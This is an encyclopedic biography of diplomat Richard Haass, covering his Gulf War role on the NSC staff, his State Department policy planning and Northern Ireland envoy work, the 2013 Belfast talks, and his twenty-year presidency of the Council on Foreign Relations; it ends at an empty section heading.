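# Richard Haass: diplomat, State Department policy planner and president of the Council on Foreign Relations

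## Education, early posts and the Gulf War White House, 1973–1993

Richard Haass, born in Brooklyn in 1951, is an American diplomat and writer on foreign policy. He worked for Presidents Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan, George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush. He was a White House adviser on the Middle East and South Asia from 1989 to 1993, then director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff and envoy to Northern Ireland from 2001 to 2003. He was president of the Council on Foreign Relations from 2003 to 2023.

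The National Security Council (NSC) staff are White House officials who advise the president on foreign and defence policy and coordinate the departments. The Policy Planning Staff is the State Department office that gives the secretary of state longer-range analysis and independent advice. A special envoy is a diplomat appointed to handle one conflict or negotiation, alongside the ordinary embassies. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, the Council) is a private, nonpartisan membership organisation and think tank, founded in 1921, that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.

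### Training and first posts

Haass earned a bachelor's degree from Oberlin College in Ohio in 1973. He then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship and earned a master's degree, followed by a doctorate.

In 1974 Haass took a summer job as an intern for Claiborne Pell, a liberal Democratic senator from Rhode Island who sat on the Foreign Relations Committee. He was assigned to work on Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean where the US Navy wanted a support base for ships in and around the Persian Gulf. The Navy's request was for only about $26 million, but many people saw it as a test of American foreign policy after Vietnam, Haass recounts in *War of Necessity, War of Choice* (2009), his memoir of the two Iraq wars. The Navy got the money despite the opposition, and the assignment gave Haass the topic for his doctoral thesis.

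In the Miller Center's *Richard Haass Oral History*, a May 2004 interview for a University of Virginia project on the first Bush presidency, Haass traces his doctoral thesis to Soviet–American naval rivalry in the Indian Ocean, and later calls it a thesis about Iran and the Persian Gulf. The descriptions overlap, since the base was there to serve the Gulf. Reference works usually date the doctorate to 1978. In the memoir, Haass writes that he returned to Oxford to complete it and joined the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, in 1977.

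He wrote there about talks on limiting the two navies in the Indian Ocean. Pentagon officials heard him give a conference paper on Congress and foreign policy and invited him to Washington, where he worked in the Defense Department in 1979 and 1980. He was one of several junior civilians who planned for crises in the Persian Gulf, at first mostly for a Soviet offensive through the mountains of northern Iran. They also planned a rapid deployment force that later became Central Command, the headquarters that ran the 1991 war.

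Under Reagan he moved to the State Department. He had been a Democrat and a critic of the Vietnam War when he started out with Pell, but he told the Miller Center that reading Solzhenitsyn and watching the British Labour Party move left had pushed him towards moderate Republicanism. One of his first tasks, in January 1981, was to write most of the papers on whether the new administration should honour Carter's agreement with Iran to free the American hostages. Several officials were open to rejecting it, but Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, successfully argued for keeping it.

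During the Falklands War of 1982, Haass ran the office for regional security affairs and sided with the officials who wanted Britain to win almost regardless of the consequences, mainly because they expected a defeat to bring down Margaret Thatcher's government. They doubted that Britain would then accept the American missiles meant to answer new Soviet ones in Europe. Another camp backed Argentina for its help in Central America, while Haig tried to mediate. Haass blamed a weak NSC staff for letting officials pursue these conflicting policies at the same time, a lesson he carried into his later job on that staff.

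From 1983 to 1985 he was also special coordinator for Cyprus, which had been split between Greek and Turkish Cypriots since 1974. He made about a dozen trips, meeting both communities and then the governments in Athens and Ankara. After the first trip he cabled home that the problem would not be that hard to solve. Everyone could already see that a settlement would probably combine a weak central government, wide autonomy for each side and some compensation, but the leaders would not accept it. Many Turkish Cypriots preferred running a small state to being outnumbered in a larger one, and Greek Cypriots balked at a deal that returned only part of what they had lost. Haass got no agreement, but the failure led him to his idea of ripeness, that a settlement has to wait for leaders willing and able to make it.

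Haass then taught decision making and foreign policy at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government for three and a half years. In the 1988 campaign he advised Senator Bob Dole, and after Dole lost, he joined George H.W. Bush's team in a modest role. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, offered him the Middle East job about a day before Haass had to tell Harvard whether he was coming back. Scowcroft later said he had wanted someone whose views on the Arab–Israeli dispute were not already fixed.

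### The Middle East job at the NSC

Haass held the rank of special assistant to the president and ran the NSC staff's directorate for the Near East and South Asia. He told the website Big Think that he was the principal adviser to Bush and Scowcroft on everything from North Africa to India. He had two assistants. When he arrived, there was no manual, and the office safes were empty because an outgoing administration's papers go to its presidential library.

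Haass gave his advice in memos, usually two to four pages long, which Scowcroft sent on to the president. Bush seldom wrote comments on them. For the first eighteen months the end of the Cold War took most of the president's attention, and Haass saw him mainly around the visits of foreign leaders. The results in that period were limited. Haass wrote the administration's first substantive national security decision paper, on Afghanistan after the Soviet withdrawal of February 1989. The resulting policy left the rival guerrilla factions to settle their disputes themselves, against his instinct that Washington should cut off the most anti-American of them. By the late spring of 1990, more than a year of work to find Palestinian negotiators acceptable to both Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had stalled. He was prouder of an effort that spring to calm India and Pakistan,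 in which American officials showed both governments simulations of how a war between them would probably go.

Iraq was another disappointment. The administration had inherited a limited relationship with Saddam Hussein's government from the Iran–Iraq war and tried to build on it, an approach Haass calls conditional engagement. In May 1990 he flew to Baghdad and told Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, that the relationship would end unless Iraq changed its behaviour. Aziz answered that Washington had already chosen Iraq as its next enemy. Haass came home discouraged but did not sense that a crisis was close.

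### August 1990

In the second half of July American intelligence watched Iraqi forces gather on the border with Kuwait. Haass (2015) recalled that most of the administration, himself included, believed Saddam was bluffing to make Kuwait cut its oil output. Charlie Allen, the intelligence officer responsible for warning, disagreed. The diplomatic news supported the majority view. Saddam had told the American ambassador on 25 July that the quarrel was easing, and the Saudis complained that an American refuelling exercise with the United Arab Emirates would spoil their mediation. But the Iraqi troops stayed on the border.

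On 1 August the CIA warned that an attack was imminent. The deputies, officials just below cabinet rank who coordinated foreign policy across departments, met for most of the day at the State Department. They concluded that only a direct appeal from Bush to Saddam had any chance of stopping the attack, and they sent Haass to the White House to persuade Bush to make it. Haass first put the idea to Scowcroft, who thought it a long shot worth trying. The two men found Bush having heat treatment for joints sore from golf, and he agreed. They were discussing how to reach Saddam, since it was the middle of the night in Baghdad, when the State Department called to report shooting in Kuwait.

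The detailed account of the following days comes mostly from Haass himself, who gave it fourteen years later and often warned that he might have a date or detail wrong. He also doubted that the archives would fill all the gaps, because no one took notes at many of the crisis meetings.

Haass advised from the start that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was unacceptable and that the United States had to back that position with action. With Kuwait, Iraq would control about a fifth of the world's oil, and Saudi Arabia would lose its freedom of action whether or not Iraq invaded it. Haass favoured sanctions but had little confidence that they would work in time to save Kuwait, so he thought early on that the United States might well have to fight.

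The full National Security Council met on Thursday 2 August, but the discussion wandered. When one official objected that oil embargoes always leak, Haass replied that this one would be different if the Navy was blowing up the tankers. Friday's meeting was more focused. Scowcroft, Dick Cheney (the defence secretary) and Lawrence Eagleburger (the deputy secretary of state) all argued that the conquest could not be allowed to last, while Bush deliberately held back his own view. Over the next day or so, Haass helped press Prince Bandar, the Saudi ambassador, to get his king's consent to American troops before Cheney flew out, since a public refusal would have been a disaster. The Saudis agreed.

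On Sunday Scowcroft called to say that Bush would arrive from Camp David in about half an hour and needed a briefing and something to tell the press. Haass, in shorts and badly short of sleep, borrowed clothes and dictated points while his colleague Condoleezza Rice typed. He met Bush on the South Lawn and reported that no Arab government had found a way to make Saddam withdraw. Bush then told reporters, "This will not stand."

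Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held it against Haass for a while, believing that he had led the president into a commitment without any proper process. Haass answered that Friday's meeting had already reached the same position, as had Bush. He was probably right about the substance, but Powell had a point about procedure, since notes that a tired official had dictated in minutes went straight to the president as he publicly set the country's aim.

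### From sanctions to war

Haass was one of six deputies who managed the Gulf crisis day to day, often meeting more than once a day. He wrote most of the group's papers. Because he attended so many meetings, he also became the president's writer on the crisis, and he brought in interpreters to check how particular words would sound in Arabic.

The group treated sanctions as a useful first step, because the military needed months to assemble a force and nobody would support a war unless the administration had visibly tried something else. Haass had not expected so many people in Congress to want to give sanctions longer. In early October he and Robert Kimmitt, the third-ranking official at the State Department, spent two hours working out how to force a decision. Haass put their plan in a memo to the president and his senior advisers. It proposed a UN ultimatum, but only after James Baker,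 the secretary of state, had quietly canvassed the Security Council, so that Washington would never ask for a vote and lose. The result was Resolution 678, which authorised force if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991.

While Baker was travelling to collect votes, with Haass on the plane, the White House moved to double the number of troops in the Gulf. Robert Gates, Scowcroft's deputy, recalled in the Miller Center's *Interview with Robert M. Gates* (2026), recorded in 2000, that Bush responded to the military's request by standing up, telling Cheney it was granted and to ask if he needed more, and leaving the room. Baker was furious at the timing, which made his diplomacy look insincere, and ordered Haass to stop the move. Haass thinks he won a delay of about a day.

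The administration went to Congress only after the UN vote, expecting international backing to make the domestic argument easier. The Senate approved the use of force by 52 to 47. In *Q & A* (2009), Helen Hare, an Oberlin student, asked Haass why more senators had not shared his view that the war was necessary, and he could only guess that politics was the reason. He believes Bush would have gone to war even after losing the vote, but concedes that he cannot prove it.

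Haass disagreed with Cheney on the night the first Iraqi Scud missiles hit Israel. The Israeli defence minister had asked Cheney for the codes that would let Israeli aircraft fly without American forces shooting at them, and Cheney was ready to agree. Haass, the most junior person in Scowcroft's office, objected that Israeli retaliation was militarily unnecessary and could break up the coalition, which included Egypt and Syria. The others came to agree with him, then so did President Bush, who persuaded Israel not to retaliate.

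### The limited aim

In *The George H.W. Bush Administration*, an essay on policy towards Iran, Haass writes that the priority in the Gulf War was to free Kuwait and make sure that Saddam could not dominate the region, while limiting Iran's gains from an Iraqi defeat. Removing Saddam was not a goal, as the preparations show. Haass wrote memos on how to contain Iraq if Saddam gave in at the last moment and kept his whole army. He says there would have been no war if Saddam had accepted every demand on 14 January.

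Haass worried more about a partial offer. A withdrawal from some of Kuwait, or a conditional promise, might have split the coalition and revived opposition at home. He was uneasy about Baker's last meeting with Aziz, in Geneva in January 1991, fearing that Baker was such a good negotiator that he might come back with a deal. Haass drafted a list of demanding military and diplomatic tests that any such offer would have to pass. On 15 February, a month into the bombing, Baghdad announced that it would leave Kuwait if a series of conditions were met, and Bush rejected the offer the same day. Haass recalls that the administration never had to use his tests.

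Bush stopped the ground war after about a hundred hours, at the end of February 1991, with Kuwait free and Saddam still in power. Shia in southern Iraq and Kurds in the north then rose against Saddam. Bush had publicly urged Iraqis to force their ruler out, but American troops stood by while the regime crushed the revolts. Critics have argued ever since that Bush threw away a victory and betrayed people he had encouraged. They also say he left the United States with an enemy it had to contain for twelve years and then fight again. Inspectors added to the critics' case when they found that Iraq's nuclear work was much further along than anyone had thought, although they gained access only because of the war.

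Haass defends the decision not to go to Baghdad in 1991. In his memoir he argues that American power is better suited to changing what other states do beyond their borders than to changing what they are, and he compares the 1991 war with the 2003 war. A few hundred Americans died in the first, which cost well under $100 billion, most of it paid by allies. The second removed Saddam, but by 2009 more than four thousand Americans had died in it and it had cost as much as a trillion dollars.

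The comparison is a strong argument against occupying Iraq but a weaker answer to criticism over the uprisings, because the United States could have helped the rebels, or at least grounded the regime's helicopters, without marching on Baghdad. Haass told the Miller Center that the aftermath was among the things the administration "didn't get quite right" and offered to discuss it, but the interviewers moved on to the 1992 election. He has no doubts about the war itself, because he thinks leaving Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in place would have taught other governments that they could do the same.

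Victory in the Gulf War also reopened Arab–Israeli diplomacy by raising American standing with the Arab states and weakening the PLO, which had sided with Saddam. Bush had long wanted an international conference. Haass had written against holding one too early but now thought the conditions were right. Haass's office drafted the letters of assurance that brought the parties to Madrid in October 1991 for the first face-to-face talks between Israel and its Arab neighbours as a group, and he wrote Bush's speech. The follow-up talks, including a group on regional arms control that he chaired, produced almost nothing before Bush lost the election and Haass left government in January 1993.

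In 1991 Bush gave Haass the Presidential Citizens Medal, one of the highest American civilian honours. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' biography *Richard Haass*, the award was for helping to develop and articulate American policy during Desert Shield, the build-up in the Gulf, and Desert Storm, the war.

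## Policy planner and Northern Ireland envoy

Haass spent most of the Clinton years at think tanks, including four and a half years at the Brookings Institution, where he directed foreign policy research. In early 2001 he returned to government as director of the Policy Planning Staff under Colin Powell, the new secretary of state, whom he knew from the Gulf crisis.

### The Policy Planning Staff

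The policy planning staff dates from 1947, when Secretary of State George Marshall told the diplomat George Kennan to set it up and to "avoid trivia." Haass advised Powell on any subject and took on special assignments with the rank of ambassador. The job left less time for reflection than Marshall had intended. In *Supporting US Foreign Policy in the Post-9/11 World*, an article for the CIA's journal, Haass (2002) admitted that "long term" often felt like later in the week. In the previous year his staff had worked on the response to the September 11 attacks, Afghanistan's future after the fighting, the Middle East peace process and ways to calm India and Pakistan over Kashmir.

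Most of this work went into internal memos, but Haass also gave speeches that tried to supply the administration with a doctrine. In an April lecture, *Defining U.S. Foreign Policy in a Post-Post-Cold War World*, Haass (2002) called this doctrine integration, by which he meant that the United States should draw other countries into arrangements that would sustain a world consistent with American interests and values. He reasoned that war between great powers had become almost unthinkable and that no country could deal with terrorism, disease or the spread of weapons alone. Washington could therefore treat Russia, China and India as partners in trade and security, and move "from a balance of power to a pooling of power". He also argued that sovereignty carried responsibilities, so a government that abused its people on a large scale or sheltered terrorists could not expect other countries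 to stay out of its affairs.

Haass's doctrine of integration described what Powell's department wanted better than what the administration did. He lost internal arguments over the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court, both the kind of shared arrangement he had in mind. He also lost over North Korea and Iran. He wanted to talk to Iran and bring it into the World Trade Organization, but Vice President Dick Cheney and his allies expected the Iranian government to fall and thought contact would only help it survive. Later events have also undercut the doctrine's optimism about the great powers. Russia and China both joined the trade organisation, and Russia went on to invade Ukraine.

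In October 2001 Haass also became the American coordinator for Afghanistan's future. He wanted a large effort to build a working state there after the Taliban fell. In the International Peace Institute's *When Should the U.S. Go to War?* (2009), he recalled that his colleagues were pessimistic about the country and kept the international security force inside Kabul. He rejects the common view that they were saving troops for Iraq, because they expected to need few there.

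### The decision to invade Iraq

In early summer 2002, Haass's staff noticed that officials at the Pentagon, the NSC and Cheney's office who favoured war with Iraq seemed to think they were winning the argument. Haass raised this in early July at one of his regular meetings with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser and his former colleague on Brent Scowcroft's staff. He asked whether she really wanted to make Iraq the centrepiece of the administration's foreign policy. In his memoir, Haass writes that she told him to save his breath because the president had already made up his mind.

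Haass hurried back to tell Powell, who suspected that Rice was exaggerating or that Haass had misread her. By the time Powell had dinner with Bush and Rice a month later, the question was how to go to war. Haass has found no formal meeting at which the administration weighed whether to do so. In *The Iraq Invasion Ten Years Later*, Haass and Gwertzman's interview for the Council, Haass said the decision "happened" more than it was made. The account of the July meeting is his own, published seven years later.

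His opposition was weaker than his later reputation might suggest. That summer he told two friends that he was 60/40 against starting a war. Like nearly everyone in the government, he believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and he assumed that any invasion would have broad international support, enough troops and a sensible plan. He says he would have been 90/10 against if he had known that Iraq had no such weapons.

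Haass wanted tighter sanctions instead. In *Revisiting America's War of Choice in Iraq*, written twenty years after the invasion, he describes a plan to slow or stop the flow of Iraqi oil to Jordan and Turkey and perhaps cut the pipeline to Syria. The lost revenue would pressure Saddam to let inspectors into suspected weapons sites. If he still refused, American forces could bomb those sites without occupying the country.

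When that argument failed, Haass tried to shape the war. He and Powell wanted Bush to go to the United Nations and Congress first, and Bush did. According to RealClearWorld's *A Tale of Two Wars* (2009), Haass also gave Powell talking points meant to show Bush that he still had a way out, but they did not work.

Haass had even less success with planning for the aftermath. He asked the CIA to study what would follow Saddam's fall, and its analysts predicted much of the disorder that came. He also wrote the longest memo of his government career, fifteen single-spaced pages on what the United States had learned from occupying other defeated countries. He said at a debate in Washington, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *War of Necessity, War of Choice* (2009), that the administration promptly rejected every lesson in it.

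### Necessity and choice

Haass made his disagreement with the Iraq war public in the *Washington Post* in November 2003, five months after he left the State Department. He called the 1991 war with Iraq a war of necessity and the 2003 war a war of choice, and later built his memoir around the distinction.

Haass's memoir defines a war of necessity as one that involves the most important national interests, where there is no promising alternative to force and leaving things as they are would cause certain and considerable harm. Self-defence is the most common case. A government does not need to be sure that such a war will turn out well, only that the results of not fighting would be unacceptable. In a war of choice, the interests are usually less than vital and other workable policies exist. Haass does not think that every war of choice is wrong, and he supported the Kosovo war of 1999, which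 NATO fought without the Security Council's approval. But he holds these wars to a stricter test, in which the likely benefits must exceed the losses by a better margin than diplomacy, sanctions or inaction would offer.

By this test, he counts the 1991 war as necessary because Iraq had conquered Kuwait and seized its oil, and months of diplomacy and sanctions had failed to get Iraqi forces out. By 2003 Saddam had done nothing new that threatened vital American interests, and Haass thought about $2 billion a year could have repaired the sanctions. He also judged the invasion a bad choice because he expected remaking Iraq to cost far more than it was worth.

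Haass thinks the Korean War began as a war of necessity and became a war of choice when American forces pushed north of the old border. He saw the same change in Afghanistan in 2009, when Barack Obama sent more troops to fight the Taliban as well as al-Qaeda. At the time he supported that decision, though he described it as a very close call.

In February 2004, a television interviewer asked Bush whether Iraq was a war of choice or a war of necessity, and Bush answered that it was a war of necessity. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official when the war began, concluded in *It Ain't Necessarily Unnecessary*, a review of Haass's memoir, that a war of necessity was simply one that Haass supported.

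Kenneth Pollack, a former NSC official who had argued for invading Iraq, made a more careful version of the objection at Brookings. He said that, outside plain self-defence, the conditions for a necessary war are highly subjective. He cited the close vote in Congress in 1991 as a sign that not everyone had thought even that war necessary. Pollack also doubted that Haass's alternatives existed in 2003. Other governments had refused to tighten the sanctions, and Saddam readmitted inspectors only when 150,000 American troops were on his border, a force that Washington could not keep there for long. Martin Indyk, who had spent two years under Clinton trying to save the sanctions, agreed that they had been collapsing but still called the war one of choice because Iraq posed no imminent threat.

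Haass replied that "this is analysis, this is not arithmetic", and that a judgement can be sound without everyone accepting it. On sanctions, he said that 85 percent of the dollars reaching Saddam came from trade the United States had chosen to ignore, so nobody had really tried to stop it.

His reply is incomplete because his definition does not settle how long a government must try alternatives such as sanctions. Haass treats six months of sanctions as a sufficient test in 1991, but twelve years of leaky sanctions as an incomplete one in 2003. His argument about the interests at stake is stronger, since Iraq had just annexed Kuwait in 1990 and had done nothing comparable by 2003. Even so, he concedes that officials who feared Iraqi weapons after September 11 sincerely believed that vital interests were involved.

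### Why he stayed

Other critics cared more about when he spoke. Korb pointed out in *A War of Choice or of Necessity?* that, eight months into a war the administration had presented as unavoidable, one of Powell's closest advisers was telling Americans there had been other options.

In early March 2003, Ann Wright, a diplomat who resigned on the eve of the invasion, wrote to Powell through the Dissent Channel, which lets State Department staff object to policy in confidence. Wright recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2013) that the reply repeated the administration's public case against Saddam, and that Haass had signed it. Answering such messages was part of his office's job, but this reply defended a decision he privately opposed. Wright still wondered whether the resignation of a senior policymaker could have made a difference.

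In the interview *Two Bushes, Two Wars*, Warren Hoge asked Haass why he had not quit. "You don't quit over the 60/40s," Haass answered. He argued that an organisation could not function if people left whenever they lost a close argument. He had also thought he could still influence the diplomacy and the aftermath, and it took him two and a half years of defeats to conclude otherwise. He doubted that even Powell's resignation would have stopped Bush. He admitted it was "always wretched" to rebut in public the arguments he had made in his memos.

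This defence of staying is reasonable for the summer of 2002 but weaker for March 2003. By then Washington had failed to win a second UN resolution and was preparing to invade with less than a third of the troops it had used in 1991, so the war already lacked the backing and troop numbers that had kept his opposition mild. Haass left in June for the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Northern Ireland, 2001–2003

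He kept one government job, as Bush's envoy to Northern Ireland, until the end of that year. He had held it since March 2001. More than three thousand people had died in Northern Ireland in the conflict known as the Troubles. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want the region to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want it to join the Republic of Ireland.

George Mitchell, a former senator with direct access to Clinton, had chaired the talks that led to the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, under which the two sides share power in a regional government at Stormont, in Belfast. Haass inherited an agreement that the parties had only partly carried out. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) still had its weapons, and Sinn Féin, the party linked to it, would not join the board that oversaw the reformed police.

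Haass worked from the State Department, made thirteen visits and mostly used American influence to push the parties, whereas Mitchell had made himself available to mediate in a crisis. Haass had unusual freedom to do so. In an interview for the academic essay *The State Department's Northern Ireland Special Envoys*, he said that the Pentagon had no role and the NSC had little interest.

David Trimble, leader of the moderate Ulster Unionist Party, resigned as head of the power-sharing government on 1 July 2001 because the IRA had not begun to disarm. In August the Colombian authorities arrested three Irish republicans and accused them of training FARC guerrillas. Haass warned that the arrests could seriously affect America's part in the peace process. After September 11 the IRA had even more reason to fear that Americans would see it as just another terrorist group, and on 23 October it announced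 its first act of disarmament.

The essay calls Haass's pressure crucial, but it also gives reasons to doubt this. The IRA had said in December 2000 that it was ready to start putting its weapons beyond use, and Sinn Féin's election gains had made a private army a political burden. Some historians think that outside governments had little effect on the peace process. Haass probably influenced the timing of disarmament more than the decision to disarm.

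He kept pressing the IRA to give up violence altogether. The Irish Times' *Bush envoy calls for bold moves to break impasse* reported that he also wanted Britain to scale back its military presence and Sinn Féin to take its seats on the policing board. Sinn Féin did not do so while he was envoy, and Britain suspended the Stormont government in October 2002.

Haass's boldest move was to cultivate the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), Ian Paisley's hardline party, which had opposed the Good Friday Agreement. This annoyed British officials, who could not imagine the agreement surviving without Trimble. When the DUP overtook Trimble's party in the November 2003 election, Haass told the British and Irish prime ministers that the result would give them more to work with. On his last visit, that December, he blamed the size of the DUP's vote on the IRA's activities, according to Republican News'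 *Haass ends role as U.S. special envoy* (2003). Stormont was still suspended when he left, but in May 2007 the DUP and Sinn Féin went into government together, as he had thought they might.

### The talks of 2013

That government still faced some of the quarrels behind the Troubles. In December 2012 Belfast's city council voted to fly the British flag only on designated days, and protests and riots followed. The next May the DUP's Peter Robinson and Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness, who led the government jointly, set up a panel of its five parties to deal with flags, parades and the legacy of the violence. They asked Haass, by then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, to chair it. The vice chair was Meghan O'Sullivan, a Harvard professor who had worked with him on Northern Ireland at the State Department.

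According to openDemocracy, this was the first such effort led by the local parties. Each party sent two members. The chairs' own summary, *Factsheet on the Draft Agreement of 31 December 2013* (Panel of Parties in the NI Executive, 2014), lists 33 days of meetings and negotiations over nearly six months, about 100 meetings with 500 people, and 600 written submissions. Haass and O'Sullivan then tried to draft a text that all five parties could sign by the end of the year.

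The last version was the Panel of Parties in the NI Executive's *An Agreement Among the Parties of the Northern Ireland Executive* (2013), which the parties had not yet agreed to.

Marches by Protestant organisations past Catholic neighbourhoods had often led to violence, and a Parades Commission outside Stormont's control decided which could go ahead. The draft would have given the job to two new bodies answerable to Stormont. Organisers would normally give an administrative office at least 25 working days' notice. Objectors would then have ten working days to complain and try to reach a deal, with a mediator if necessary. If they failed, a seven-person authority led by a senior lawyer could change the route, limit the numbers or, in exceptional cases, ban the event. A legally binding code of conduct would forbid sectarian abuse and paramilitary-style clothing.

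The panel considered a single flag policy for all local councils, a new flag for Northern Ireland and a limited role for the Irish flag beside the British one, but agreed on none of them. The parties repeated only that paramilitary flags should be banned, and left the other questions to a commission on identity, culture and tradition. Seven of the commission's fifteen members would be politicians, and it would hold public discussions before making recommendations.

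The draft went furthest in its proposals for dealing with the past. A Historical Investigations Unit with full police powers would take over the unsolved killings that two existing bodies were reviewing. One of those bodies still had about 600 cases, involving some 800 deaths. An Independent Commission for Information Retrieval would collect information from people who had taken part in the violence and pass it privately to victims' families who asked for it. Courts could not use what those people told the commission, but prosecutors could still charge them on other evidence, so this was not an amnesty. The commission would also look for wider patterns, such as collusion between governments and paramilitaries. The parties could not agree on who counted as a victim.

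Haass and O'Sullivan (2013) warned in a Belfast newspaper on 27 December that the divisions over the text were "many and deep". A last session of about eighteen hours ended without agreement early on 31 December. Sinn Féin thought the proposals could work, and the leader of the moderate nationalist Social Democratic and Labour Party said he would recommend a general endorsement. Herald Scotland reported that the cross-community Alliance Party liked the section on the past but criticised the other two. Neither unionist party would sign. The DUP said it "profoundly disagreed" with some of the language, though Robinson denied that the process had failed. The Ulster Unionists rejected the draft in January.

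Haass's idea of ripeness, which he drew from his work on Cyprus, applies to this kind of failure. In *Conflicts Unending* (1990), which included Northern Ireland among its cases, he set four conditions for a conflict to be ripe for settlement. The parties must want an agreement, their leaders must be strong enough to compromise or too weak to refuse, there must be a formula that each leader can defend at home, and all sides must accept the negotiating process.

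The parties to the 2013 talks had no formula for flags, because that dispute was really about whether Northern Ireland was British or Irish. They had most of a formula for dealing with the past, and the process was not the problem, since they had designed it themselves. The leaders' political situation was probably a bigger obstacle than the dispute over flags. Unionist politicians faced elections in May 2014 and voters who were already angry about the flag at Belfast City Hall. Stormont would carry on whether or not they signed, and Haass could set a deadline but had no way to penalize them for missing it.

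Ripeness is easier to use in hindsight than in advance, since an analyst can find a missing condition after any failure. The Stormont House Agreement, though, which the British and Irish governments and the parties reached in December 2014, offers some comparison. Those talks also covered a budget crisis, and British money gave the parties a reason to settle that they had lacked a year earlier.

The Stormont House agreement kept both of the draft's main institutions for dealing with the past, the investigations unit and the information commission, along with a group to promote reconciliation and the commission on flags and identity. On parades, it did little more than accept in principle that Stormont should take charge. The Council on Foreign Relations says in its biography of Haass that his talks provided the foundation for the agreement, which is fair as far as the past is concerned.

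Neither of the two main institutions was operating by mid-2026. A bill before the British Parliament would give investigations to a reformed Legacy Commission instead of Haass's unit. According to a UK government fact sheet, the bill would also set up the information commission jointly with Ireland, at first as a pilot. Westminster Brief's *Troubles Legacy Legislation* (2026) shows that members of Parliament were still asking in July why the bill had been delayed.

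## President of the Council on Foreign Relations, 2003–2023

Haass became the Council's fourteenth president on 1 July 2003. He had run its national security programmes in 1995 and 1996. His predecessor, Leslie Gelb, had created the Council's task forces and begun reaching the public through websites, according to the Council's *Richard Haass, Director of Policy Planning at the State Department* (2003). Haass stayed for twenty years; no earlier president had served more than about thirteen.

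### How the Council works

The board elects the Council's members, who must be American citizens or permanent residents who have applied for citizenship. A candidate needs a nomination from a current member and at least three supporting letters. Members pay dues and can attend most of the nearly one thousand events the Council holds each year. Speakers in Haass's last year included the secretary of state, the president's national security adviser and the foreign ministers of Ukraine and Cuba.

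The Council's think tank, the Studies Program, employs fellows who write books and reports and brief Congress. It is the largest item in the budget, at $29.1 million of the $80.4 million the Council spent in the year to June 2023, according to the Council's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). The Council's magazine, *Foreign Affairs*, has its own editor and publishes many outside writers. It brought in $11.7 million that year and cost $13.2 million.

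The president runs the staff and sits on the board. He can decide which subjects get fellows and money, and he spends much of his time with donors and speakers. He does not set policy positions for the Council, because it takes none as an institution.

The Council still plays a part in policy under that rule because the people it brings together take positions of their own. A task force, for example, is a group of experts and former officials who study one problem and publish recommendations in their own names. One on State Department reform had its conclusions ready for Colin Powell when he took office in 2001. Carla Hills, then a vice chairman, mentioned this in the Council's *Annual Report* (2002), but admitted that a task force's immediate effect is often hard to measure.

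The Council also runs the International Affairs Fellowship, which since 1967 has sent academics and businesspeople into government for a year and given officials a year to do research. About 650 people have taken part. Some of the Council's influence probably comes through careers like theirs, and this influence is even harder to trace than that of a report.

### What grew under Haass

The accounts for the year to June 2002, a year before Haass arrived, give a baseline for his presidency.

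| | Year to June 2002 | Year to June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 4,075 | 5,234 |
| Members outside the New York and Washington areas | 1,455 | 2,257 |
| Operating expenses | $26.4 million | $80.4 million |
| Investments | $142 million | $564 million |
| Membership dues | $3.4 million | $9.0 million |
| Annual giving | $3.2 million | $10.1 million |

Consumer prices rose by about 70 percent over those 21 years. After adjusting for inflation, the Council's spending grew by roughly 80 percent and its investments more than doubled. Rising stock markets accounted for some of the investment growth, as they did at every endowed institution, but donors also added $12.2 million to the endowment in the last year alone. Haass wanted the endowment to pay for about a third of the Council's activities, and by 2023 it did.

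Staff numbers are harder to compare because the 2002 report lists about 230 people, including adjunct and visiting fellows, while the 2023 report has no headcount.

Membership grew by 28 percent, much more slowly than the budget. More than two thirds of the additional members lived outside the New York and Washington areas, which made the Council more national. It remained a small body that chose its own members.

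In Washington, Haass moved the Council from a small rented office to its own building on F Street, near the White House, where it could hold events as large as those in New York. The think tank took on global health, energy, cyber policy, and women and foreign policy. Print subscriptions to *Foreign Affairs* doubled to more than 200,000.

Haass often pointed out that an organisation with five thousand members left out 330 million other Americans. He developed programmes for state and local officials, religious leaders, local journalists, teachers and students. Among them is World101, a free collection of about six hundred online lessons on international affairs. In Model Diplomacy, students play members of the National Security Council or the UN Security Council and decide how to respond to a crisis. Convene the Council, made with the civics organisation iCivics, is an online game for children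 aged twelve and up.

David Rubenstein, the Council's chairman, called education its fourth pillar, beside the think tank, the membership and the publications. The education programme still accounted for only about 4 percent of spending in 2023, and its cost of $3.4 million was lower than the year before. Rubenstein wrote that the programmes reached millions of people, but the annual report contains no evidence of how much they learned. The board has since increased funding for education by setting up a Richard Haass Center for Education, which had over $40 million in commitments by the time of the report.

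### Cyberspace and emerging technology

At least three task force reports published during Haass's presidency dealt with technology at length, beginning with *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet* in 2013. *Innovation and National Security* (2019) warned that the United States was losing its lead over China in fields including artificial intelligence. It recommended raising federal spending on research and development from 0.7 to 1.1 percent of GDP and making it easier for foreign science graduates to stay.

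*Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* followed in July 2022. Its chairs were Jami Miscik, a former CIA official, and Nathaniel Fick, a technology executive. The group concluded that the era of the global internet was over and that American policy had to assume a more fragmented, less secure and less free network. It wanted Washington to build a coalition of allies around a trusted internet, put more pressure on hostile states, declare some targets off limits for its own cyber operations, and adopt better rules at home, including on privacy. President Biden had already chosen Fick as the State Department's first ambassador for cyberspace when the report came out. Fick took office that September, which put him in a position to act on its recommendations.

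The Council gave less attention to artificial intelligence on its own. In May 2023, think tanks from around the world discussed how to govern it at a meeting of the Council of Councils, a network that the Council convenes. Members discussed AI at the Council's national conference the next month. The Council's AI work since July 2023 has taken place under Haass's successor, Michael Froman.

### Groupthink and donors

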